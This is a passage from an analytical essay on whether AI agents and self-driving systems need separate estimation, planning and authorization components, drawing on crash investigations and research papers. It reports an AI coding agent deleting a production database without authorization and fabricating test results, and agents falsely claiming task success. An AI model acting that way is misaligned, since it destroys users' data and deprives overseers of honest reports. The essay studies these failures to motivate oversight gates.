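An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly illustrates this problem with a 2026 attack on Instagram accounts. It says attackers hijacked more than 20,000 accounts by asking Meta's AI-assisted recovery system for what looked like a routine recovery. It blames a design that let an AI interface start account changes without an independent authorization check. It also criticizes, more generally, systems that accept convincing language as validation.

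Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, gives the first-hand account. Users locked out of their accounts could ask the support tool to email them a password reset link. According to Meta, the tool worked as intended, but a bug in a separate code path kept the system from properly verifying that the address the requester supplied matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent reset links to strangers, who could log in if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication.

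The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by a breach that occurred on April 17 and was discovered on May 31. Meta describes its count for Nebraska as an upper bound, because the real owners may have requested some of those resets. If Meta counted the same way elsewhere, the number of hijacked accounts would be lower than the total.

Krebs on Security (2026) described a video, released by hackers, that appears to show the method. In it, the attacker connected from near the target's usual location and told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant then sent that address a one-time code that allowed a password reset. This fits both O'Reilly's description of a request that succeeded because it looked routine and Meta's explanation that an ordinary program failed to compare two addresses.

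The case therefore shows the harm that results when nothing effectively checks ownership before a reset, but not that an LLM was persuaded by the attacker's story. If Meta's explanation is right, the design included a separate check that didn't work, and a conventional web form with the same bug would have been just as vulnerable. Meta said it would fix the address check before relaunching the tool.

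### All three jobs: nobody can locate the error

If one model goes straight from observations to actions, a bad result could come from a false belief, a poor plan or a mistaken view of what is allowed. TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution* argues that tightly coupling reasoning and execution leaves a business without a reliable way to inspect decisions before they become actions, though the article offers no data.

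The Replit incident of July 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell which job failed. Xu and colleagues cite a report in The Register in which a user of Replit, an AI coding platform, said its agent had deleted a production database without authorization and fabricated data and test results to conceal failures. The agent might have mistaken the production database for a test copy, expected the deletion to solve a problem, or misjudged its permissions. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the user's account isn't enough to tell which is right.

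The account implies that no effective safeguard was in place against the deletion. An authorizer that refused to delete production data would have prevented it under any of the three explanations, even if nobody found the cause. It would not have prevented the fabricated test results. Guarding against those requires an independent record of what the tests returned.

Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, proposes testing each stage of a decision separately. The framework, published in June 2026, treats an agent as a POMDP and has four layers:

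- Beliefs: are the agent's probabilities well calibrated? Dixon measures this with the Brier and logarithmic scores.
- Forecasts: do the predictions that follow from those beliefs match later outcomes?
- Actions: do the agent's decisions produce better results than a simple benchmark policy?
- Utility: does the objective that the agent maximizes match what the organization wants?

The framework has no separate layer for authorization. Dixon puts regulatory objectives and operational constraints under utility, which risks turning prohibitions back into costs.

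Dixon tested the framework on data in only one case study, a simulated portfolio of nine assets with market data from June 2024 to June 2026. At each decision, an LLM assigned probabilities to five economic states, such as "recession" and "crisis". A forecasting model and an optimizer then used those probabilities to choose the portfolio.

In the belief test, the LLM gave "crisis" an average probability of 55 percent, but crises occurred in only 33 percent of periods. It gave "AI boom" 7 percent, compared with an actual rate of 28 percent. This fault did not show in the system's investment results, which looked good. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 1.68, compared with 1.26 for an equally weighted portfolio of the assets, although that portfolio grew faster.

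This is weak evidence about the beliefs themselves. The test covered only 18 decision periods, and nobody can observe the true economic state, so Dixon inferred it from later market returns. He calls the results exploratory. Two supposedly different comparison strategies also have identical results on every measure, which suggests an error in at least one of them.

The case study doesn't show that the framework can find the cause of a failure, either. To test that, someone would have to put a known fault in one layer, such as a wrong forecast, and see whether the checks identified it. Dixon also didn't compare the system with one in which the LLM chose the portfolio directly.

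### Would an ideal agent need the separation?

An ideal agent would lose nothing by combining all three jobs. Suppose an agent has correct beliefs given its evidence, values that account for every harm, and enough computing power to find the action with the highest expected utility. It can follow any policy that a system of separate components could follow, including one that consults a rulebook before every action. It can also follow policies that the separate system can't, because messages between components leave out information and a gate removes some actions. If Π_merged and Π_separate are the two sets of available policies, Π_separate lies inside Π_merged, so

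max over Π_merged of E[U] ≥ max over Π_separate of E[U].

Dixon uses the same reasoning to prove that more information can't reduce the value an optimal decision maker can achieve. The best choice from a larger set is at least as good as the best choice from a smaller one.

On this view, treating a prohibition as a penalty isn't a mistake. If L correctly accounts for all the harm of breaking the rule, including the damage to the manager's authority, then breaking it is right whenever the gain exceeds pL. For example, if someone is injured behind the fire door, the ideal agent opens it, but a separate authorizer whose rules don't mention emergencies would block that action.

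The mathematics is sound, so anyone who disputes the result has to reject one of its assumptions. One assumption is that the agent's beliefs are correct, including its estimate of its own gains. An error of 50 seconds in that estimate was enough to send the robot through the fire door. The agents that Advani studied often made a more basic error, claiming success when the database showed failure. A separate authorizer can also have false beliefs, but it only needs to be right about the facts used in its rules.

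The assumption of correct values requires L to be the right size in every situation. Li and colleagues' agents had the rules in their instructions, but most of the models still broke them often. Writing "do not change lab results" is easier than giving the harm of changing them a number that is right against every possible target. Real models are also biased toward their own proposals, unlike the ideal agent.

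The objection is stronger against separating estimation from planning. A planner can use almost any detail about the world, so a separate estimator may leave out something important. In *Agent-BRACE*, a belief model that stayed frozen while the policy trained did worse than no separate belief. An authorizer usually needs far fewer facts, and the main drawback of separating it is that it refuses some good actions.

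Even if an agent were ideal, the people responsible for it would need evidence of that before they could safely remove the gate. Let ε be the probability that the agent is flawed, c the cost of the gate when the agent is sound, and H the harm that the gate prevents when it isn't. The gate is worth having if

εH > (1 − ε)c.

If the harm from a flaw is 100 times the cost of the gate, the gate is worthwhile once the probability of a flaw exceeds about 1 percent. If the gate would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold is about 2 percent.

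## What goes wrong at the joins between components

Separating the three jobs creates a new source of error in the messages that pass between the components. Suppose the delivery robot may open a door only when nobody is behind it, and the estimator reports "nobody there". The authorizer can't safely rely on those two words alone. A usable message has five parts:

| Part | Example | What can happen without it |
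|---|---|---|
| Value | Nobody within 4 meters of door 12 | The authorizer applies the report to the wrong door or the wrong distance |
| Uncertainty | 2 percent chance that somebody is there | A guess counts as a fact |
| Time of measurement | 14:02:07.0 | An old reading looks like a new one |
| Source | Corridor camera 4 | Two reports from one camera look like independent confirmation |
| Period of validity | 1 second | The authorizer has to guess how long the report stays true |

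How long a state estimate stays valid depends on what it describes. A wall that the robot saw an hour ago is probably still there, but a corridor that was empty ten seconds ago may no longer be.

*ADF-EA*, the system for governing robot execution, specifies such requirements for each command. In its heating example, a device counts as having reached 80 °C only after three consecutive readings between 79 and 81 °C. The readings must be one second apart, at most 20 seconds old, and from a sensor separate from the heater.

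Two road accidents show the harm that can follow when a message lacks some of this information.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

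| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
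| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of objects in its class, but it discarded the past positions whenever the class changed. A single position gives no speed or direction, so a woman walking across the road appeared as a series of new objects, each standing still or traveling along the adjacent lane. The software also did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Even the right classification would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for the software to measure her movement.

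The failure occurred at the join between classification and path prediction. The sensors had tracked the woman for more than four seconds, but the system lost her tracking history whenever it changed her classification. The predicted path also did not indicate that her classification kept changing, which would have been a reason to slow down.

The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. The design did not allow full braking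 only to reduce the force of a collision, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, hitting the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The delay probably mattered less than the lost history. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking, within the software's limits, would have reduced the impact speed to 30–35 mph. The main constraint was a limit on how quickly braking could build up. Uber later quadrupled that limit, and the higher limit would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. With four seconds' warning, the car could have stopped.

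The Volvo that Uber had modified had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent one. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

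A merged design might not have made the same mistake, because a model that maps several seconds of sensor data directly to steering and braking has no separate label whose change could erase a track. But it would have needed training examples of people crossing away from crosswalks, a situation Uber's designers had left out. Uber later repaired the modular system by keeping an object's track when its class changed and by adding midblock crossing as a possible pedestrian goal. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the crash.

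Both the software and the operator failed as safeguards. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

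Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). That report deals mainly with what the company told officials. The engineering consultancy Exponent analyzed the technical causes. Koopman (2024) combined the two accounts into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

The car stopped tracking the woman reliably two seconds before it hit her. Its collision detector relied on tracking data from just before the impact, and the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. The detector wrongly reported a side impact. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her and began to pull over 0.05 seconds later. Exponent also found an error in the car's estimate of its position, according to Carrier Management (2024).

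Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* names the collision detector as the component involved. It describes the defect as pulling over when the car should have stayed where it was.

The wrong estimate caused harm when it passed to the planner. The detector based its report on a track that had already become unreliable, but the planner received a definite label, "side impact", and acted on it. Suppose that clearing the lane is worth 1 unit and that moving with a person under the car does 1,000 units of harm. The car should then pull over only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below about 0.1 percent, and the label doesn't give the planner that probability.

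The car also restarted without anyone's approval. Koopman argues that restarting should have required at least an override from Cruise's remote staff, because the car's recent data suggested that it had struck a pedestrian. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. An authorizer could have applied a simple rule, such as "after a collision, stay still until a person has checked". This would have required only detecting a collision, not identifying which part of the car was involved. However, cars following such a rule would block traffic after minor bumps.

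The car finally stopped because of a different kind of evidence, a slipping wheel. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made the wheel spin, and the software responded by slowing the car to a stop. Without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

A merged design could have used a side camera's image, which showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but it might not have learned to interpret it. Insurance Journal (2023) quotes Cruise's estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, so training data would contain very few examples.

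Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, and Uber's system reported none in Tempe. Testing each component against its own specification could therefore have missed both problems.

### The gap between checking and acting

Even a complete and correct message can be out of date by the time the system acts on it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Suppose the delivery robot wants to open a door:

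| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The camera shows nobody within 4 meters of the far side |
| 0.5 s | The authorizer approves opening the door |
| 2.0 s | The robot reaches the door and starts to push |
| 3.0 s | The door is fully open |

A person who starts 4.2 meters away and walks at 1.4 m/s reaches the door after 3.0 seconds and may be hit. The approval was correct for the state the camera recorded, but that state had changed by the time the robot acted.

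One remedy is to check again at dispatch, as the orchestrator for robot crews did. If the camera looks again at 1.9 seconds, the person is 1.54 meters away and the authorizer can refuse. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the door takes until 3.0 seconds to open. For a person who walks at speed v, the clear distance at the last check has to exceed

v × (time the action ends − time of the last measurement),

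which here is 1.4 × 1.1, or 1.54 meters. The authorizer should add a margin for people who walk faster.

Another remedy is to make each approval expire a fixed time after the camera takes the measurement it relies on. With a limit of one second, the approval in the example expires at 1.0 seconds, and the robot has to ask again before it pushes. If the period started at approval instead, a slow authorizer would let the robot act on older data.

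Software systems can also number each version of the state. Suppose a customer is owed $500, and two agents each get approval for a $400 refund based on version 7 of the account. The first refund changes the account to version 8. The database then rejects the second because its approval refers to version 7. Without the version number, the customer would receive $800. The database has to compare the numbers and make the change in one indivisible step, or another change could occur between the comparison and the update.

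Version numbers don't solve the problem in the corridor, because a person can approach the door without any program recording a new version. *ADF-EA*'s proofs assume that something protects the interval between observation and action. Its tests ran in simulation, so they don't show how well that assumption would hold with real devices.

### When two checks fail together

A system can use two checks so that one catches what the other misses. If each check misses 1 percent of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both miss

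0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, and p is the miss rate of each check, the probability that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation between misses | Dangerous actions that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

If two checks each miss 1 percent of dangerous actions, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses makes joint misses about 11 times as common as they would be if the checks were independent. When one check misses a dangerous action, the other also misses it about 11 percent of the time.

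Such a correlation usually comes from a common cause, a single fault that defeats several components meant to fail independently. If the planner and the authorizer use the same estimate, an error in it can lead the planner to propose a dangerous action and also make that action look safe to the authorizer. In Tempe, a safety check that used the same predicted path as the planner would have found no conflict until 1.2 seconds before impact. Worst-case margins might not have helped, because error bounds around a wrong path can also be wrong. Volvo's braking system had its own sensors and software, so it could have detected a danger that Uber's software missed.

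Two components that run on the same LLM can also fail together, because separate prompts don't fill gaps in its training. Models from different companies may still share errors if they learned from similar data. A short program that checks a database is more likely to fail in different cases from the LLM, provided the LLM doesn't supply the facts the program checks.

Independent checks must be designed to work together, as the conflict between Uber's and Volvo's systems shows. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. More checks also mean more unnecessary refusals. If either of two independent checks can block an action, and each wrongly blocks 2 percent of safe actions, together they block almost 4 percent of safe actions.

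### Evidence that an action worked

Information also has to travel back after an action. A device may acknowledge a command but not carry it out, or carry it out but not report back. *ADF-EA*, which researchers at Huawei described in September 2026, therefore counts a step as done only when it has evidence of the step's effect.

Each command has a contract that states when the system may use it, what effect it should have, what evidence would show that the effect occurred, and what to do after an interruption. The planner uses the contract to choose actions. The runtime, which sends commands to the devices, uses the same contract to authorize and verify them.

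Suppose a robot has to open a cabinet, put a cup inside and close it. If the planner asks to repeat a step, the answer depends on the evidence:

- If the evidence shows that the cabinet didn't open, the robot may try again, provided that the contract allows a retry and the robot has attempts left.
- If the cabinet opened but somebody has since closed it, the robot may reopen it because the next step needs an open cabinet.
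- If nobody can tell whether the robot put the cup inside, it may look again or stop, but it may not repeat the placement.
- If the cabinet is still open, the runtime refuses a pointless second command to open it.

The rule for missing evidence can leave a task unfinished, but sometimes no better rule exists. If the controller cannot tell success from failure, and repeating a successful action would do harm, then trying again may cause that harm, while never trying again may leave the task unfinished. *ADF-EA* proves that no controller in this position can guarantee eventual success while also ruling out false claims of completion and duplicate actions.

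The main test used 17 simulated conditions, including missing, outdated and misattributed evidence. The task could be completed in 14 of them, and the other three tested whether the system would stop. *ADF-EA* compared itself with its own versions of two published algorithms, ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls, and with a system that forwarded every request:

| Result | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | No checks |
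|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with adequate evidence | 14 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Accepted as complete with the goal unmet | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Commands that broke the rules | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Improper repeats | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Stopped safely | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Verified Tool Calls also reached the physical goal in all 14 conditions, so it fell short in its evidence and in the actions it took along the way. The comparison favors *ADF-EA*, because its developers chose the conditions, many of which involve faults it was built to handle. The conditions are variations on only three tasks, and the test used no LLM.

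In a smaller test, an LLM agent carried out simulated household tasks. In three runs, the experimenters closed a container after the agent had opened it, and the agent reopened it and finished the task each time. In three other runs, they hid the evidence that the agent had put an object in the container. The agent never repeated the placement, but it gave up on all three tasks even though the object was already inside.

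The guarantees also depend on correct contracts and accurate sensors. When the developers froze the contracts and tried six new combinations of tasks, the system handled five. The sixth could not start because the software wrongly required an action to bring about a fact that only needed to stay as it was.

### Narrow messages, delays and refusals

A message can be accurate and still leave out what the planner needs. In San Francisco, 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car's impact, its software had predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian that were consistent with the two colliding. The software did not consider that possibility, so the prediction gave the planner no reason to slow down. A list of separate paths leaves out how road users may affect each other. Designers can add such details to the message if they know in advance which ones matter, or they can train the components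 together.

Each join can also add delay. Suppose the estimator, planner and authorizer each start a new cycle every 100 milliseconds and take 50 milliseconds to compute a result. New information takes 150 milliseconds to pass through all three if it always arrives just as a cycle starts, and 450 milliseconds if it always just misses the start. A car traveling at 20 m/s covers 3 meters in the first case and 9 meters in the second.

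The Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Its software predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before impact and sent braking and steering commands 0.16 seconds later. The car traveled about 14 feet in the 0.53 seconds between her entry and those commands.

Refusals also need enough detail for the planner to choose its next step. If the authorizer returns only "denied" to the delivery robot's planner, the planner has no basis for choosing whether to wait, look again or take the detour. A useful refusal gives the reason and the permitted next steps. For example, "the corridor reading has expired, look again" calls for a new observation, whereas "fire doors are outside your clearance, ask the manager" rules out another attempt without the manager's permission. However, a misled planner could use this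 detail to search for a loophole.

*ADF-EA* sends its decisions back to the planner, but the LLM doesn't always respond well to them. In simulated tasks that involved leaving a room, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needed 118 model calls with *ADF-EA* and 89 without it, partly because it kept repeating proposals that the runtime had refused. The extra calls came with some gain in reliability, as the model falsely declared the task complete in 6 of 18 runs without *ADF-EA* and in none with it.

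## How much data it takes to learn and trust each design

Tests with a few dozen runs, like those of *ADF-EA*, can reveal common failures but not rare ones. A driverless car has to work for years without a serious failure, so its developers need evidence about events that may happen once in millions or billions of decisions. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued that developers need far less data to get that evidence for a modular design than for an end-to-end one.

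### Testing the system as a whole

Suppose testers want to distinguish a system that fails at an acceptable rate ε from one that fails twice as often. The worse system fails once in 1/(2ε) examples on average. With far fewer examples than that, probably neither system will fail, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. If ε is one in a billion, the worse system fails once in 500 million examples on average.

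This limit applies to checking a finished system. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect that training an end-to-end system to the same standard would take several orders of magnitude more data.

They also give a bound for a system with no failures in m independent examples. With confidence 1 − δ, its failure rate is at most

4 ln(1/δ)/m.

For a million examples and 99 percent confidence, this is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, or about 18 in a million. The factor of 4 comes from a general-purpose inequality. An exact calculation gives about 5 in a million, which is still far too high for a car.

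### Multiplying component failure rates

Suppose a car hits another vehicle only if its camera, radar and lidar detectors all miss that vehicle. If the detectors fail independently, testers can estimate how often all three miss by multiplying their individual failure rates, each of which takes much less data to measure than the combined rate.

Exact independence is unlikely, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a weaker condition. A failure z₂ is c-approximately independent of a failure z₁ if

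P(z₂ | z₁) ≤ c P(z₂).

With c = 1.1, the radar detector is at most 10 percent more likely to fail when the camera detector has failed. If each of n components meets this condition with respect to the ones before it, then

P(all n fail) ≤ cⁿ P(z₁) P(z₂) … P(zₙ).

Take three components with no failures in a million examples. To be 99 percent confident about all three at once, testers replace ln(1/δ) with ln(3/δ), which gives each component a failure rate of at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. With c = 1.1, the bound for all three failing together is

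(1.1 × 2.3 × 10⁻⁵)³ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

That is about a billion times lower than the bound for the system tested as a whole. Even if each component failed ten times in the million examples, the bound would rise only to about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³.

To see how strong this claim is, suppose the examples are camera frames taken ten times a second, so a million frames take 28 hours to record. The whole-system bound allows one failure every hour and a half, while the component bound allows one every 200,000 years. Successive frames are also very similar, so a million frames contain much less information than a million independent examples. Nearly all the extra assurance comes from the assumption about c.

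### When failures coincide

Fog can impair both a camera and a lidar, and an unusual object can defeat several detectors if none was trained on anything like it. Either would be a common-cause failure. Suppose one example in 10 million contains a condition that defeats all three detectors. A million test examples have a 90 percent chance of not including it, so the detectors could all have perfect records and a joint failure bound of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The true rate of joint failure would be at least 10⁻⁷, more than six million times higher. If that condition is the only cause of detector failures, then c is 10 million, not 1.1.

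If the three detectors always fail together, their joint failure rate equals the failure rate of any one of them. The test then supports a bound of about 2 in 100,000, the same as for the whole system.

Measuring c takes as much data as the method was supposed to save. Suppose two detectors each fail once in 100,000 examples. To check that the second is at most 10 percent more likely to fail when the first does, testers need examples on which the first has failed. Even if the second detector handled all of them correctly, testers would need about 420,000 for 99 percent confidence, and they would have to run about 42 billion examples to find that many. Testing the pair directly for joint failures would also take about 42 billion.

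Testers can reduce this number by causing failures deliberately, for example by covering the camera and checking whether the radar detector still works. But this method tests only the causes of failure they have thought of.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also multiply a detector's failure rate by the chance that a vehicle is in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead. They assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle there than elsewhere, because nearby vehicles are easier to detect and rare types of vehicle are more often at the side of the road. The first reason is reasonable, but the second is weaker, because ordinary vehicles are also more often elsewhere than directly ahead. Rare types might still make up a larger share of the vehicles in dangerous positions than of those elsewhere, in which case the assumption could fail. An overturned truck, for example, is hard to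 recognize and is also likely to be lying across the road. The pedestrian in Tempe was likewise both unexpected and in the car's path.

### Chains and backups

The multiplication applies only when a system failure requires several components to fail at once. Many modular systems are chains, in which any one component can cause a system failure. If an estimator, a planner and a motor controller each fail once in 100,000 examples, and each failure causes an accident, the accident rate can be as high as 3 in 100,000. The 2016 paper therefore adds the failure rates of subsystems that prevent different kinds of accident, so the gain comes from backups within each subsystem.

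The argument therefore supports a separate authorizer more than it supports separating estimation from planning. A planner usually can't correct a false belief, but an authorizer can block a bad plan, so harm requires both the planner and the authorizer to fail. This advantage would be weaker if the two shared an estimate.

The paper's bound for the whole system also includes the chance that the system fails even though every component worked. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that such events, such as a tire exploding, are rare enough to ignore. The Uber and Cruise crashes cast doubt on this assumption, because neither involved a reported hardware or software failure. If components that meet their specifications still combine to cause an accident once in 10 million examples, component tests can't show that the system's accident rate is lower than that. Measuring the rate of these accidents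 requires testing the whole system, which again takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

Both authors worked at Mobileye, which sells modular driving systems, so they had a commercial interest in the conclusion. The mathematics is correct given its assumptions, but the paper contains no measurements of how often real components fail together.

### Learning from labeled steps

A design may also affect how much data a system needs to learn its task. With intermediate supervision, the training data include correct answers for intermediate steps as well as the final answer. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) presents a task that becomes learnable with intermediate supervision. It points out that the 2016 result concerned verification and did not identify such a task.

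In their task, the input is a string of d bits, and half of the positions belong to a hidden subset. The network has to determine whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. For example, if the hidden positions are 1, 3, 4 and 6, the string 10110010 has three 1s in those positions, so the answer is "odd".

This is hard to learn by gradual improvement because a guess that gets all but one of the positions right still agrees with the correct answer only half the time, so the training signal doesn't show that the guess is close. Intermediate labels give the answer for pairs of hidden positions, then for pairs of pairs, and so on. For the first pair in the example, positions 1 and 3, the label is "even". With 100 bits there are about 10²⁹ possible hidden subsets but only 4,950 possible pairs, so each step is a much smaller problem.

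Wies and colleagues prove that with these labels, a simple recurrent network can learn the task in a number of training steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of d. The labels mainly reduce computation here. Each example gives one equation about the hidden positions, so slightly more than d examples are usually enough to find them by ordinary algebra, without the labels. For some other tasks, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can learn from final answers alone in a practical amount of time, but a network can learn from labeled steps.

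The benefit also appears in practice. In an experiment cited by Wies and colleagues, a model trained on the intermediate calculations added eight-digit numbers with more than 99 percent accuracy, compared with about 35 percent for a model trained without them. But errors can accumulate when the model relies on its own intermediate answers. If each of 50 steps is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the final answer may be wrong in up to 5 percent of cases.

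### Does the number of steps matter?

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that applies the same function T times. Each time, the function reads the text so far and adds one symbol, and the last symbol is the answer. Let D be the VC dimension of the set of functions the learner considers, a measure of how many different patterns of outputs those functions can produce. In the worst case, learning from final answers alone takes a number of examples proportional to D × T. If the examples show every step, learning takes at most on the order of D × log T examples.

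*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removed the remaining dependence on T, the number of steps, by showing that if D is finite and the steps are labeled, the number of examples needed has a limit that does not grow with T. Without those labels, the number needed may stay the same as T increases, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between.

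One of their constructions shows where the difference comes from. Each candidate function contains a secret sequence of 0s and 1s and, given the beginning of that sequence, writes the next bit. Suppose that T is 100, the sequence begins with 100 zeros, and the inputs are strings of 1 to 100 zeros. The final answer for an input of k zeros is bit number k + 100 of the sequence. Each final answer reveals one secret bit, so a learner has to see most of the 100 inputs to predict most of the answers. With labeled steps, the input of 100 zeros reveals all 100 bits.

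These theorems assume that one of the candidate functions is always right and that training and test examples come from the same source. A car or robot may violate the second assumption because its own actions affect what it sees next.

The results also assume that every step uses the same function. Joshi and colleagues note that if each step uses a different function, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, even when every step has a label. An estimator, a planner and an authorizer are different functions, so the theorem does not apply directly to a system built from them. Such a system may need few extra examples because it has only three components, but the saving in the theorem comes from reusing one function rather than dividing the work among several.

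### When the steps are harder than the answer

Some intermediate steps are not worth learning. In another construction by Hanneke and colleagues, each question has its own secret bit, unrelated to the others. The function alternates between writing the secret bit and writing 0, starting with the secret bit. If the number of steps is even, the final answer is always 0, so an end-to-end learner needs no data. A system that had to get the first step right could never learn to, because the secret bits for old questions don't help it predict those for new ones.

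This construction does not contradict the theorem about labeled steps, because its set of functions has infinite VC dimension. The construction is artificial, but similar situations arise in practice. A car should brake for an object in its path whether the object is a bicycle or a vehicle, yet in Tempe, switching between those labels contributed to the crash. Requiring a component to output such a label can make the task harder than necessary.

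### The cost of labels

Counting examples leaves out the work of labeling them. An example with 1,000 labeled steps may take 1,000 times as many labels as one with only a final answer. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, compared these costs for tasks in which the next state depends only on the current state and the next input, and the same rule applies at every step:

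| What the learner has labeled | Growth in examples needed | Growth in total labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, worst case | Proportional to T | Proportional to T |
| Every step | Need not grow with T | Proportional to T |
| Steps that the learner selects | Slower than any power of T | Slower than any power of T |

Labeling every step therefore may not reduce the total number of labels. The saving comes from choosing which steps to label. The method of Rajaraman and colleagues splits long problems into short ones and trains several models on the short problems that earlier models got wrong. It then combines the models by voting and chains the results. Each short solution has to be very accurate, since keeping the final error rate within 25 percent after chaining 100 segments means the average error rate per segment should be at most 0.25 percent.

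This method needs a person or program that can supply the correct state at any chosen step. That is possible for arithmetic, but a person may find an agent's hidden state as hard to determine as the agent does.

None of these results requires separate components. Wies and colleagues trained one network on all the steps, and the later theorems concern one function that the system reuses. Similarly, an end-to-end driving model can learn from labels to predict the positions of other cars as an extra output, while still using other details of the image to steer. The developers benefit from the labels without restricting the planner to a fixed message.

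The validation argument requires some separation, because outputs from one network are likely to share its errors. But the separate components don't have to be an estimator and a planner. Two end-to-end models with different sensors and training data could also back each other up, if either could stop the car and their failures were close enough to independent.

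## Evidence from driving and robot manipulation

It takes experiments, rather than theorems about data, to show whether separate components drive a car or move a robot arm better in practice, but few experiments change only the architecture. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), for example, describes a driving model that is built on a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained on about 3 million frames its developers collected themselves. If such a model drives better than an older one, the reason could be its architecture, its size or its data.

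The label "end-to-end" is also a poor guide to what is inside a system. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that many systems with this label still compute maps, object positions and forecasts as intermediate results. They are end-to-end because developers train all the parts toward the final plan. Some of the intermediate results serve only as extra training targets and are dropped after training. Others remain available while the car drives, and only those let another component check the car's estimate before the car acts.

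### One network with distinct tasks

Engineers traditionally build a self-driving system as a chain of models that detect objects, track them, forecast their movement and plan a path. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, argued that such a chain loses information at every handover and accumulates errors, because developers optimize each model for its own target. Their system, UniAD, keeps the tasks distinct but connects them in one network:

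1. It combines the images from several cameras into a single view from above.
2. A tracking module follows other road users, and a mapping module marks lanes, dividers and crossings.
3. A motion module forecasts several possible paths for each road user.
4. An occupancy module forecasts which patches of ground will be occupied.
5. The planner combines these results with a command such as "turn left" and proposes a path.

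The modules exchange lists of numbers called queries, which can carry more detail than a box and a label. Hu and colleagues first trained the tracking and mapping modules, then the whole network together, so that they could also use planning errors to adjust the modules that supply the planner.

UniAD finally adjusts the proposed path τ̂ to the path τ with the lowest value of

λ₁ · d(τ, τ̂) + λ₂ · Σ_t D(τ_t, O_t),

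where d measures the distance between the two paths, and D is large when the car would be close to ground that the forecast O_t marks as occupied. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. This step makes collisions costly but forbids nothing, so it belongs to planning and not to authorization. It also offers no protection against a road user missing from the forecast.

Hu and colleagues compared versions of the network on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives:

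| Version | Average distance from the human driver's path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, as separate outputs of a shared network | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
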